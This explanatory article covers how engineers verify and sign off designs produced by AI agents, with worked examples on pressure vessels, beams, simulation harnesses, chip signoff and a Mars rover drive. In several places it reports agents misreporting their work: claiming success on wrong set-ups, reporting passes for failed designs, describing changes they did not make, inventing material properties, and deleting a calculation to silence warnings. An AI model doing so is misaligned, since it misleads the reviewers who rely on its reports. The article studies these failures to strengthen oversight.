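# Checking and Signing Off Engineering Work Done by AI Agents

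## What does signing off an engineering design involve, and what changes when an agent did the work?

Signing off an engineering design means formally deciding that it may go to its next stage, such as manufacture, installation or use. A named person or body makes the decision and is responsible for it. Engineers review one another's work this way because people make mistakes at a steady rate. *System Verification*, an article in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, gives one to three errors an hour as the best case for people trained in a specific operation.

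In 2026, AI agents do some of the engineering work that people sign off, including setting up simulations, sizing structures, writing control code and running tests. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools and reading their results. Agents' designs go through checking procedures that engineers developed for work done by other engineers.

### From requirement to approval

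Suppose the owner of a chemical plant needs a one-off steel vessel to hold 5,000 litres of gas at up to 10 bar, about ten times atmospheric pressure. The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive applies, and in this example the vessel falls in the highest of the directive's four hazard categories. The manufacturer first analyses the hazards and turns the owner's need into requirements for pressure, temperature range, contents, corrosion, and loads from pipes, supports, wind and earthquakes.

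A design engineer then sizes the wall. In a thin cylinder, the stress around the circumference equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the wall thickness. For ordinary ferritic steel, the European Union's general rule limits the stress to two-thirds of the yield limit (where the steel starts to deform permanently) or five-twelfths of the tensile strength, whichever is smaller. The limit for a steel with a yield limit of 240 megapascals and a tensile strength of 410 megapascals is therefore 160 megapascals.

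The engineer multiplies that figure by 1 if tests show no significant defects in the whole series of welded joints, by 0.85 if inspectors test a random sample, and by 0.7 if they only inspect the welds visually. For a vessel 1.5 metres across, the minimum wall thickness is then 4.7, 5.5 or 6.7 millimetres, before any allowance for corrosion, so a manufacturer that tests less needs more steel.

The simple formula fails where the shape is complicated, such as where a pipe enters the wall. There, a stress analyst can run a finite-element simulation, which divides the part into thousands of small elements and computes how each one deforms under load. The manufacturer had to do calculations as well as any tests, because European Union law allows tests alone only when pressure times volume is below 6,000 bar-litres, and this vessel reaches 50,000.

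The manufacturer then chooses a notified body, an inspection organisation that an EU member state has authorised for the task, to check the work independently. Its engineers examine the design documents, check the material certificates, approve the welding procedures and verify the qualifications of the people who did the joining. Once the vessel is built, they inspect it and either run the proof test or have someone else run it. Normally, a test crew fills the vessel with water and raises the pressure to at least 14.3 bar, which is 1.43 times this vessel's maximum allowable pressure. A second formula, which accounts for temperature, can give a higher test pressure. The notified body then issues a certificate of conformity, and the manufacturer attaches the CE marking and signs a declaration of conformity.

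American practice divides the work similarly. The Fabricator's *Building your first ASME code vessel, start to finish* (2013) follows an air tank through a workshop that builds to the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). The company's engineers do the calculations, and an outside inspector double-checks them and sets "hold points", where work stops until the inspector approves it. Under the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *The National Board & ASME Guide* (2026), the inspector witnesses the final pressure test and may sign the certificate of inspection only when the vessel is complete and complies fully with the code.

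*Verification* means checking that a design or model meets its stated specification, as the vessel's proof test does for pressure. *Validation* means checking that a design meets the real need, or that a simulation matches the real world closely enough for its use. If the plant's process surges to 13 bar, a vessel can pass every check against a 10-bar specification and still not meet the plant's need. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases verification as "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" NASA engineers use test, analysis, inspection or demonstration for both, so the method alone does not show which one an engineer has done.

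An *acceptance criterion* is a limit or condition that the result must meet, such as no significant leak at 14.3 bar. It is fixed before the check because anyone can find a limit that a known result satisfies. European Union law requires a manufacturer that validates a design by experiment to have a test programme, with criteria for acceptance or refusal, before testing starts. Any notified body responsible for the design must accept the programme. *Evidence* is a recorded result tied to one identified version of a design, such as a test report that carries the vessel's serial number. If a welder later moves a nozzle, the report no longer describes the vessel, and under NASA's process such a change may mean planning and performing the verification again.

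*Independence* is separation between whoever produced the work and whoever or whatever checks it, so that one mistake does not affect both. *The management of temporary works in the construction industry* (2010), from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reproduces a four-step scale of independence for checking scaffolds, props and other temporary structures. A colleague from the same team may check a standard solution or a simple design. A more involved design needs checking by an individual who took no part in it and was not consulted by the designer, and a complex or innovative one needs checking by another organisation. *Checking regime for permanent building works* (Dundar, 2026) likewise ties the category of checking to risk for permanent buildings.

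*Sign-off* is the formal decision described at the start, made by a named person. CITB, Britain's construction training board, has a template certificate for temporary works with separate parts for the designer and the checker to fill in. The designer certifies that "reasonable professional skill and care" went into the design. This describes how the designer worked but doesn't guarantee that the structure will stand.

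### What a signature can mean

Approval can include checking a result, accepting the remaining risk, and taking legal responsibility. Different people may do each of these.

Checking means comparing a result with a criterion. In a pressure test, for example, a competent technician can record that the gauge showed 14.3 bar and the vessel did not leak. For a simulation, a short script can make the comparison.

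Some risk remains after every check has passed. The relief valve may stick, or an operator may misuse the vessel. Under European Union law, the manufacturer must remove hazards as far as is reasonably practicable, protect against those it cannot remove, and inform users of what is left. Someone still has to decide that the remaining risk is tolerable, a judgement that measurement can't replace. American military rules make this decision a separate formal step. Under the system safety standard reproduced on AcqNotes, a defence procurement website, a representative of the users must concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. An older USAF airworthiness bulletin requires the program manager to document the acceptance of safety risks before the technical authority may certify the aircraft's design.

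Legal responsibility can rest with someone who did little of the checking. The notified body examined the vessel's design and oversaw its test, but under European Union law the manufacturer takes sole responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity. An agent can do much of the checking without changing who must accept the risk or sign the declaration.

### What engineering agents do in 2026

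A language model on its own only produces output, usually text. The *harness* is the software around it that gives it tools, runs them, records what happened and controls when to stop or ask a person. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes how an agent with simulation software among its tools takes the engineer's place in building the simulation model, running the solver and reading the results. The paper's harness passed 16 of 18 runs on six finite-element benchmark problems.

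Similar systems exist across much of engineering. *Beyond Executable Models* (2026) surveys agents for finite-element analysis, mechanisms with several moving bodies, process plants and power grids. It also covers a group of agents that builds automotive control models in Simulink, a block-diagram modelling tool, then generates tests and checks compliance across 38 software requirements. *CFD Forge* (2026) presents an agent that runs a fluid-flow simulation from a plain-language request. The typical applications in *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) include an agent that rearranges a turbine blade's cooling holes over repeated flow simulations, and agents that write scripts for chip-design tools. These systems vary greatly in maturity. Lei and colleagues note that companies already deploy coding agents at commercial scale, while they report encouraging results for other branches of engineering.

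The redesign of a stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel in the body open, shows how people and an agent can divide the work. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra a computer-aided design of a magnesium stent with about 1,650 adjustable values for its geometry. The agent had to lower the strain in the bends, where the metal deforms most, without narrowing the expanded stent, making it shorten noticeably more or using more metal. With a limit of 15 simulations of about two hours each, it cut the strain measure by 32%. The calls to the language model cost about US$19, and no person intervened during the session.

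People had written the simulation set-up, chosen which features of the stent could change, and fixed the objective and limits before the first call. A separate script scored every design. Starostina and colleagues leave the set-up to a person because weaker language models accept wrong set-ups and report success. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) concludes that agents should augment engineering capability and not replace engineering judgment. In the stent study, people used that judgment mostly to define the problem, and the agent made nearly all the choices of shape.

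### What changes for the person who signs

The engineer who sized the vessel can explain why its wall is 5.5 millimetres thick. In the stent run, the agent set 1,263 values at least once, and no person chose any of them. Most designs have only 27 to 40 distinct values to understand, because they use the same shape for whole families of bends. The agent also submitted reasons and predictions with each candidate. But the person approving the design still sees its decisions only after the agent has made them.

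Some of those decisions are hard to notice. Lei and colleagues asked for a simulation of a cube under compression without giving its size, material or load. The language model immediately returned a 193-line script for a 10-millimetre steel cube squeezed by half a millimetre. When the system included a step for clarifying the task, the agent asked about the missing details first. An engineer who receives only the finished script has to spot assumptions that nobody discussed. This fits poorly with US licensing law, under which an engineer who seals a design is expected to have had "responsible charge" of it, meaning direct control and personal supervision.

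Agents also produce work faster than people can read it. Grosser (2025), in *The Intelligent Workflow*, draws on a year of interviews with engineers, founders and researchers and expects the engineering cycle to shrink from months to minutes. That looks too strong for difficult parts, because the stent simulations alone took about thirty hours of computing. Grosser also expects that generating designs will come to take little effort while selecting among them takes a lot, which fits the stent study well. One run of a more detailed simulation, on an earlier design by the same agent, took 39 hours, longer than all 15 optimisation runs put together.

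In that longer run, which covered the full deployment, the strain measure was 14% lower than in the original stent, and the most damaged spot had 63% less damage. But the new design needed about 16% more force to crimp onto its balloon, neighbouring tips touched at full crimp, and damage passed a critical threshold in 8.6% of the metal, up from 7.0% in the original. The agent's limits covered none of these drawbacks. A script can confirm that a design meets every limit, but someone has to read further to find the extra crimping force and decide whether it is acceptable.

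The third change is that one system may now produce both the design and the evidence for it, so the evidence may not be independent. Suppose the owner's order gives the vessel a normal working pressure of 10 bar and a maximum of 12, and an agent takes the 10 for the maximum. It sizes the wall for 10 bar and writes a test procedure for 14.3. The vessel passes, although the correct test pressure was at least 17.2 bar. Nobody falsified the result, but the test was based on the same wrong maximum as the design. MathWorks' *You Would Not Trust a Human Without Evidence* warns that an agent's test can reflect the same flawed assumption as the work under test. MathWorks sells Simulink and so has a commercial interest in its proposed remedy, executable system models, but the warning applies whatever tools a company buys.

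Developers can restore some of the separation. The agent in *CFD Forge* proposes actions, while a separate assessment determines whether the simulation meets the acceptance criteria. Starostina and colleagues went further for the one design they put through the longer simulation, using a model that two other researchers had built and the agent never saw. The difference resembles that between a check by a colleague and a check by another organisation. Safety standards call for a company to show that a tool is reliable enough before relying on its output without a full check, a process known as tool qualification.

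Whether a person can properly sign off an agent's design therefore depends on what evidence they receive, how much evidence is needed given the harm a failure could cause, and who is accountable for the decision.

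## How does a harness gather evidence and bring it to a person?

The person who signs off an agent's design has to judge it largely from records, and the harness produces most of them. MarkovSim, the finite-element harness from the previous section, is a good example because Lei and colleagues counted every stop for review and reported the outcomes. Its agents build and run models in Abaqus, a commercial simulation program.

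### From a request to an approved plan

MarkovSim divides the work among three agents that run in sequence. The first turns an engineer's text, drawings and data into a problem specification. It converts mixed units to a single system, compares its draft with a checklist and asks the engineer for whatever is missing. For the compressed cube in the previous section, it asked seven questions. One was whether the base should be fully fixed or held only vertically, which would let the cube spread sideways. Without this step, the language model had fixed the base completely, which changes the stresses near it.

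The engineer must then confirm the specification. At this stage the agent asks only for what it needs to choose a modelling approach, such as geometry, materials, loads and supports, and leaves finer details until they come up. MCP-SIM, another simulation system that Lei and colleagues discuss, infers every missing detail itself. This spares the engineer some questions, but a wrong guess goes into the model unless someone spots it in the completed specification.

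The second agent writes a plan in which each step is a short contract with three parts. The objective is what the step must achieve. The approach lists the modelling operations and the values they need, without solver code. The verification describes how to check that the step worked. In one benchmark, a thin hemispherical shell under point loads, the fifth step names points and edges of the shell so that later steps can refer to them.

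The agent starts building only after the engineer approves the plan. An unsuitable element type or material model is easy to correct then, before later steps depend on it. Approving the plan also fixes the acceptance criteria before any results exist, which matters because the agent drafts those criteria itself.

### Building and checking each step

The third agent builds the model one step at a time. It writes a script for each step, runs it on a temporary copy of the model and applies two checks. The runtime check tests whether the script runs in Abaqus without an error. The physical check tests whether the model now represents the physics in the plan. For the physical check, the agent reads back properties of the model, such as the type and number of elements, and renders images to check details such as the direction of a load. If both checks pass, the step goes into the main model. If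 either fails, the agent writes a diagnosis and tries again.

MarkovSim records the script, the results of both checks and the diagnosis for every attempt. It also records any correction an engineer makes, which becomes part of the step's specification from then on. After each accepted step, the harness regenerates an inventory of parts, materials and loads directly from the Abaqus file, so the inventory matches the model even if the agent's notes are wrong.

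The agent asks the engineer when it is uncertain, when a decision matters enough to need engineering judgement, or when a step still fails after a fixed number of attempts. In the last case, the engineer can allow more attempts, discuss the problem or end the run. A harness can enforce the limit by counting attempts. But the agent has to recognise its own uncertainty before it can ask for help, so an agent that is confident and wrong will carry on without asking.

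### Results from 18 runs

Lei and colleagues ran each of their six benchmark problems three times, using Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the agents. Sixteen of the 18 runs passed, with answers within 10% of a published reference value. The researchers chose that margin because sound models can differ by several percent when they use different solvers or meshes, but it is still fairly generous. All three runs of a tapered cantilever beam gave a stress 7.0 to 7.8% above the reference, a consistent difference that a reviewer would want explained.

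In these runs, another AI system played the engineer in place of a human, using Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable Anthropic model. Lei and colleagues wanted a reviewer that did not know the published answers and had no memory of earlier runs, which they could not guarantee with a human expert. The AI reviewer saw the problem statement, model files, results, pictures and scripts, but not the agent's diagnosis notes.

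The runs produced 134 review checkpoints, about seven each. The proxy approved the work at 79.9% of them and corrected it at the other 27. All the corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, not the software. The cantilever needed no corrections in three runs, while a buckling problem with an L-shaped bracket needed three or four in every run, so the average approval rate is a poor guide to how much attention a particular job needs.

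The agent's own checks caught most mistakes. Of its 134 repairs, 117 fixed a fault in the step it was building. Eight faults passed the checks for their own step and entered the main model, where the agent later repaired seven. In four of the eight, the script had departed from the plan and the agent had checked it too loosely, although the same check worked in other runs of the same problem. An agent that performs its own checks can apply them more strictly in one run than in another. Lei and colleagues recommend adding deterministic checks, which give the same result every time, across several steps.

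In one of the two failed runs, a unit mismatch surfaced only when the agent extracted the results. The attempted repair damaged the nearly finished model, and the run ended without an answer, which an engineer would notice. The other run gave a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, confusing tension with compression. It passed both layers of checks and the proxy's review. For a brittle material, which withstands much more compression than tension, such an error could decide whether a part cracks.

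The study shows that a harness can turn a long simulation job into a few specific review questions. It can't show how well people would answer them, and Lei and colleagues leave trials with practising engineers to future work. The proxy and the agents also ran on models from the same developer, so they may miss the same problems.

### A harness that calls a person last

*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for MAPDL, a finite-element program from Ansys, that calls a person only after automatic repairs have failed. When a simulation fails, the harness first applies fixed repair rules. It then has the language model rewrite the script using the solver's error log, and supplies more context if that fails. The harness also controls the number of retries and when to stop. In the experiment, it could force up to three more rounds if the model tried to stop after a failed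 simulation.

Lin and colleagues ran an agent on 50 simple structural and thermal problems, three times with each of three strategies. The agent completed 69% of runs with no repair, 77% with fixed rules and 93% when the language model rewrote its own scripts. A run counted as completed if it produced at least one picture of the results. Two people who did not know the strategy separately scored the pictures from 0 to 4 for correctness and completeness. One rater's scores, which the paper uses for its main results, averaged 2.74 with no repair, 3.17 with rules and 3.59 with rewriting. The difference between rules and no repair was not statistically significant. The rewriting strategy was also allowed up to four simulation attempts, compared with two for rules and one for no repair.

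A repair can change the problem that the simulation solves. When meshing fails, one repair rule doubles the element size, which makes the model easier to run but usually less accurate where stress changes sharply. Another substitutes a different type of element. The simulation then finishes normally, and a reviewer who receives only the picture can't tell that the mesh is coarser than planned.

One weakness of calling people last is that they hear about runs that could not be fixed but not about runs that passed after a questionable repair. MarkovSim's early approvals suit sign-off better because the engineer settles the intent before the agent builds anything, but they take more time, with about seven reviews for each fairly small benchmark problem. Nobody has yet run the two harnesses on the same problems, so this comparison rests on their designs.

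### What an evidence package should hold

A MarkovSim run makes about 500 to 1,150 calls to the language model, far more than an engineer will read, so the harness has to condense its logs into an evidence package. This is a set of records sent with the design to the person deciding on it. The table shows seven items that cover most of what that person needs, using invented details for the gas vessel from the previous section.

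| Item | Example for the vessel | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Design version | Revision C, with a fingerprint of the model file | Confirm that the results belong to this design |
| Inputs | The owner's order, pipe loads, steel data | Repeat the work from the same starting point |
| Tool versions | Language model, harness and solver | Find affected designs if a tool proves faulty |
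| Logged assumptions | 10 bar taken as the maximum pressure | Correct a misreading before the test |
| Results against criteria | Wall stress of 125 megapascals, limit 136 | See how much margin remains |
| Failed attempts | Two meshes failed; the third uses larger elements | Judge whether a repair weakened the analysis |
| Open questions | No wind load given for the site | Supply the answer or refuse to sign |

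The fourth row would have exposed the agent's earlier mistaken assumption about the vessel's maximum pressure. An engineer who knows that the order allows 12 bar can catch the mistake there in seconds, but it is much harder to spot in the finished calculation, where the numbers are all consistent with each other.

Most research on such records comes from software engineering, where agents already do much of the work. *Information Needs in Code Review* (Estes, Khanmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven things that code reviewers want to know and assesses which of them an agent's recorded steps can supply. Seven came from an earlier study of 900 review discussions, and four reflect newer concerns about agents. The steps directly show where a change came from, because they include the agent, the model and the task prompt. They give partial evidence on most of the other questions, such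 as why the agent made the change and which alternatives it tried. They can't show whether the change needs a specialist's knowledge, so someone still has to notice, for example, that a vessel with frequent pressure cycles should go to an expert in metal fatigue.

Estes and colleagues want the reviewer of test results to see which checks ran after the last change, who wrote each one, and whether the agent altered a check between runs. A pass on the project's existing tests carries more weight than a pass on a script the agent wrote during the job. They would also label the agent's reasoning as its explanation, to separate it from what the tools recorded. They cite an analysis of 23,247 code changes by agents in which the most common mismatch was a description of work that the change did not contain.

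The proposed summaries also include discarded edits, requirements the agent never acted on, and runs that hit a time limit. In an engineering package, these would go under failed attempts and open questions. Each item cites the step it came from, and a program confirms that the step exists and contains the quoted text, but it may not be able to confirm that the summary draws the right conclusion from that text.

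Estes and colleagues have not yet tested the summaries on reviewers. When they do, they will mainly measure how often people approve incorrect changes. Giving reviewers more information may not help. In one study they cite, showing reviewers the agent's full record did not produce the best balance between catching wrong changes and accepting right ones. They also report that an agent's reasoning can mislead automated checkers that read it. MarkovSim's proxy avoided this risk by never reading the diagnosis notes. A human reviewer could get some of the same protection by studying the results before the agent's explanation.

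### Signed process records

A reviewer can ask a human colleague about a design decision months later, but an agent's reasoning is lost when its session ends unless something has recorded it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record that links an agent's sessions to the code change they produced. Both authors work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code packages, and their design relies on this kind of package store.

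Software outside the agent's control records each session in a log, including prompts, tool calls and results. The log has separate fields for the language model that the user requested and the one that ran. When the change is complete, the software computes a digest of each log, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the log. It then writes a statement that identifies the exact version of the code and lists the log digests, the harness version, the accountable owner and the outcome. The statement can also include the tools, the guidelines the agent received, the task and any human reviewer. The software then signs the whole statement.

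Before the change can be merged or released, a separate program verifies the signature, confirms that the statement refers to the version about to go out, and recomputes the digests of the logs. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the program blocks the change. GitHub treats a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so Kainan and Hershman specify that the evidence check must fail outright rather than report "skipped".

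Engineers could apply the same method to a simulation model or a drawing, since any file can have a digest. If someone then moved a nozzle in the drawing, the digest would no longer match and the gate would reject the old stress report.

The signature shows only that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has edited it since. A false claim can carry a valid signature, and the record will omit any session the capture software missed. Kainan and Hershman therefore keep both the logs and the signing key out of the agent's reach. Their general format makes the reviewer's name optional, so a company that wants human review has to add a rule that blocks changes without a name. Even then, the name is weak evidence of how carefully that person reviewed the change. The paper describes the system's components but does not report on them in operation.

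### Planning a drive on Mars

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) has put an agent's plan through simulation and human review, then used it to drive a Mars rover, which nobody can go and rescue. Human planners normally mark out a rover's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and transmit it to the rover. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models planned two routes for the Perseverance rover in December 2025. The models worked from orbital images and slope data, and identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples.

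Before sending the drive commands to Perseverance, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover. They verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

People also reviewed the plans. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers needed to make only minor changes. In one place, the drivers divided the route through a narrow corridor more finely than Claude had, because ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides. Sand is a serious hazard for a rover, and in 2009 Perseverance's predecessor Spirit drove into a sand trap and never moved again. The extra photographs made the drivers' review independent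 in a way that a second reading of Claude's data could not have been.

The rover's navigation system was a further safeguard. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) explains that the system photographs the terrain as Perseverance moves, maps the hazards and chooses its own course between waypoints. A slightly misplaced waypoint therefore won't necessarily send the rover into a rock. A pressure vessel cannot correct its wall thickness in service, so more of the checking has to happen before approval.

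Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that JPL's engineers expect this method to halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives are too few to establish how often the agent would plan a bad route. The case is still a strong example of procedure because the team used its everyday simulation, added information the agent did not have, and had people decide whether to transmit.

### Checks before a chip goes to manufacture

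Chip companies built automated gates into their design process long before agents arrived, because mistakes are expensive. Sending a finished design to the factory, known as tape-out, can cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an agent that designs processors. An error found late may force the company to make the chip again with new masks, the patterned plates that print the circuit (*Design Conductor 2.0*, 2026).

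A chip design has to pass checks by several programs before it is manufactured. A design-rule check compares the layout with the factory's limits, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires. A layout-versus-schematic check confirms that the drawn layout contains the intended circuit. Timing analysis tests whether signals arrive within the clock cycle. Another program calculates the unwanted resistance and capacitance of the wiring, so that engineers can simulate the circuit again with those effects included. Engineers call this stage "signoff", although a person still has to decide whether to pay for manufacture.

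Checks of this kind suit agents well because an agent can run them from a command line and read the results as text. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 chip-design systems that use language-model agents, including one from 2023, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026. The survey treats each transfer of work as a handoff that the receiving tool or engineer has to accept, and an agent's own report of success is not enough. For example, if an agent rearranges a circuit's logic gates to save power and a further check finds that the new circuit no longer behaves like the old one, the layout stage rejects it, however much power it saves. The supporting files also have to match, because an outdated file of timing limits can cause violations even when the circuit is right.

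The three vendors in the survey, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, now offer agents that call such tools. Liu and colleagues summarise the products from the vendors' own material. A Synopsys workflow writes circuit code from a specification, generates tests and calls verification tools repeatedly. Cadence's products cover circuit code, testing and physical layout, and Siemens' agent coordinates work through to the final manufacturing checks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a stronger claim, Cadence's June 2026 announcement of a "fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design", and labels it as a vendor announcement.

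In July 2026, Siemens and Nvidia presented agents that run for long periods and verify their own work, according to Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026). The agents propose actions, which Siemens' established simulation and checking programs test at every step. In Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust*, an engineer asks an agent to measure and verify a library of standard circuits under all operating conditions. The engineer writes "I am going to bed" in the prompt and tells the agent to resolve any problems alone. Siemens says the job now takes days instead of weeks.

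MarkovSim's agent can ask when a decision needs engineering judgement, but an agent given that prompt can't. It has to settle every ambiguity itself, and the checking programs can detect a wrong choice only if it breaks one of their rules. Letting the agent work overnight is reasonable if it records each such choice and the engineer reviews the list in the morning. Siemens' article, which is marketing material, describes automatic debugging but no such list.

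*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) describes a way to separate the designer from the checker when general-purpose coding agents design analogue circuit blocks. A human set the written specification and the acceptance criteria. A design agent worked from the specification in an isolated environment, and a second agent supervised it without giving design advice. An independent verifier then reran the layout checks and recalculated the main performance figures from the simulator's raw output, so the check did not depend on the design agent's report.

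In one run, the design agent worked from a simplified reference design and took 18.9 hours, without human intervention, to produce a circuit that converts analogue signals to digital ones. The circuit's main measure of signal quality was 63.7 decibels, against a target of at least 60. In another run, an unsupervised agent laid out a more precise converter in 28.6 minutes, but the converter missed its own performance target once the simulation included the wiring. Yoshioka found that agents sometimes report a pass when the design has failed, and concluded that verification has to be independent of the design agent.

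Yoshioka's supervising agent also asks the design agent to list failures that the standard layout checks can't detect, and to test for them. A reviewer needs this list because passing results can cover less than they appear to. Three of the four blocks passed only for typical transistors at 27°C, while the converter also passed with unusually slow and fast ones. None of the work accounted for random differences between neighbouring transistors, which can spoil an analogue circuit. Those limits belong next to the passes in the evidence package, where the person deciding whether to manufacture the design will see them.

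## Which errors does a simulation or test reveal, and which does it miss?

Some errors are easy to notice because the solver stops with a message or a result breaks a limit. A *silent error* lets the simulation or program run normally but give a plausible wrong answer. Finding one usually requires comparing the model with something outside it, such as the original request or a separately built model.

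### A beam that passes with the wrong supports

Suppose an agent has to check a 6-metre steel floor beam that carries 30 kilonewtons per metre, roughly the weight of three tonnes on every metre. The beam is an IPE 300, a standard European I-section 300 millimetres deep. It is simply supported, meaning its supports hold the ends up but let them rotate. To pass, the beam must sag by no more than its length divided by 250 (L/250), or 24 millimetres.

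Under a uniform load, the middle of a simply supported beam sags by 5wL⁴/(384EI), where w is the load per metre, L is the length and E is the stiffness of steel, 210 gigapascals. I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the section's shape resists bending, and is 8,356 cm⁴ here. The formula gives 28.9 millimetres, so the beam sags too much to pass. The next standard size, IPE 330, would sag by 20.5 millimetres and pass.

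Suppose the agent mistakenly fixes both ends against rotation, as if thick concrete walls gripped them. The formula becomes wL⁴/(384EI), and the calculated sag drops to 5.8 millimetres, a fifth of the true value, so the IPE 300 passes easily. The highest calculated bending stress also falls, from 242 to 162 megapascals. The simulation gives no warning, and the support forces still add up to the 180-kilonewton load on the beam. Anyone who approves the design on this evidence will get a floor that sags too much.

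Agents do get supports wrong. In the MarkovSim study, the language model fully fixed the base of a cube without being told to. *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems turn structural drawings into finite-element models. The paper's own system produced a correctly formatted description 90% of the time but scored only 0.60 out of 1 for detecting the supports. The general-purpose models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.54 at best. Newer models may read drawings better, but a correctly formatted description is weak evidence that the supports are right.

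### Five questions about a simulation

In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) group the checks on a simulation by the question each is used to answer. The Stanford researchers built a harness around GEOS, a program that simulates fluid flow and rock deformation underground, and used it on problems in storing carbon dioxide (CO₂) in deep rock. The table lists the questions in their order and applies each one to the beam with wrongly fixed ends.

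| Question | Example from CO₂ storage | Result for the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | The input file has the required parts and the solver finishes | Passes |
| Are the inputs admissible? | The rock has a positive density | Passes: every value is normal for a steel beam |
| Do the inputs match the request? | The injection rate and stopping time are the requested ones | Fails: the ends should be free to rotate |
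| Does the result obey physics? | The stored CO₂ increases by the mass injected | Passes: the supports carry 180 kilonewtons |
| Does it agree with a reference? | The results follow those of a trusted run | Fails: 5.8 millimetres against 28.9 |

Only comparing the model with the request or with a reference reveals the mistake, and someone has to supply both the request and the reference. If the agent calculated the reference sag itself and used the fixed-end formula again, both figures would be 5.8 millimetres and the check would miss the mistake. The gas vessel's test had a similar flaw, because it used the same wrong pressure as the design.

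### Getting a simulation to run

Agents have become good at fixing the errors that a solver reports. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) gave simulation problems to ordinary coding agents with no special features for engineering. Their largest test was FoamBench, a set of 110 fluid-flow problems for the open-source simulator OpenFOAM. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, solved 71.8% of them when limited to two simulation tool calls per problem. This limit left almost no room for repairs, because most problems need one call to build the mesh and another to run the solver. With up to ten calls, the agent solved 96.4%.

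The agent solved 106 of the 110 problems whether or not it was told to reflect on its files before running them. The repairs probably worked because the solver's messages gave the agent information that it could not get by rereading its own work.

FoamBench counts a problem as solved only if the computed velocities and pressures closely match a reference solution, so the 96.4% is the share of problems solved correctly, not just run to completion. However, the problems are adapted from OpenFOAM's official tutorials, and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials, it solved 80.9%. A design office will rarely have a worked solution so close to its own problem.

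The same approach did much worse on FEABench, which uses COMSOL, a commercial simulator for problems that combine several kinds of physics. The agent has to produce a specific number, such as a temperature, within 10% of the reference value. The best agents did this on 5 of 15 problems (33.3%). Shi and Zhang ran each configuration only once, so a difference of one or two problems on such a small set means little.

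Many benchmarks do not compare the computed numbers with reference values. Of the ten that Shi and Zhang list, four check only that the simulation runs, and another four add a language model's verdict. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on several problem sets where Shi and Zhang counted a problem as solved if the simulation ran to completion. Those problems may be easier than FEABench's. FoamBench allows a fairer comparison because it scored some configurations both by execution and by the computed fields, and the two scores differed by roughly 20 points. A company told that an agent solves 100% of a benchmark therefore needs to know what counted as solving it.

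A repair can also remove the calculation along with the error message. While Taverniers and colleagues were developing their harness, an agent regenerated a whole input file to get rid of some warnings. The new file no longer contained the event that drives the solver, and the simulator exited without taking any time steps. In response, the researchers added a check that repairs keep the required parts of the file, and they allow only small, local edits to user-supplied input files.

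### Checking the inputs

A program can reject invalid inputs before a simulation starts. *PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes a heat-flow harness with nine rules for doing this, including checks for a conductivity of zero or less, a very coarse mesh and a model with no boundary conditions.

These rules don't check whether a possible value is the right one. In one experiment, Adhikari and colleagues asked for simulations with three fictional materials whose properties existed only in the project's database. The agent scored a perfect 1.00 for using the correct properties when it had the database, but made properties up and scored 0.34 when it didn't. An invented conductivity will pass a rule that only requires a positive number. A company could have the same problem with a supplier's new alloy that isn't in any handbook.

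Taverniers and colleagues tested whether an agent's valid input files were also correct. They asked the agent to write files for two problems. In one, a plume of CO₂ rises through porous rock. In the other, one well injects CO₂ into brine-filled rock while a second well draws fluid out. The agent made 80 attempts, 20 with each of four versions of the harness. The researchers accepted an attempt only if the simulation finished, passed every applicable physics check, and matched the request.

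Without help, the language model produced a structurally valid file in 5 of 20 attempts. The simulator's format has about 275 types of element and almost 3,000 attributes, which change between releases, so a model that relies on memory easily writes outdated syntax. The researchers then gave it current documentation, working examples and fixed instructions, a step they call grounding. All 20 files were then valid, but the researchers could not accept any of the simulations.

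The files still described the wrong situation. All ten plume attempts had the wrong initial pressure and temperature, and nine of the ten well attempts set well pressures that did not relate to the rock pressure as requested. Ordinary code that tidied up units and cross-references did not help by itself. Acceptance rose to 20 out of 20 only when fixed rules also calculated the initial conditions and well controls from the values in the request.

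This is a strong argument for having rules, rather than the language model, do routine calculations. A person can inspect a rule once, and it will then do the same thing every time. But the researchers developed the rules on these same two problems, so the perfect score doesn't predict how the harness would do on an unfamiliar one. The harness also logs each default that the rules supply, but it can't show which of the other values the language model copied from the request and which it guessed.

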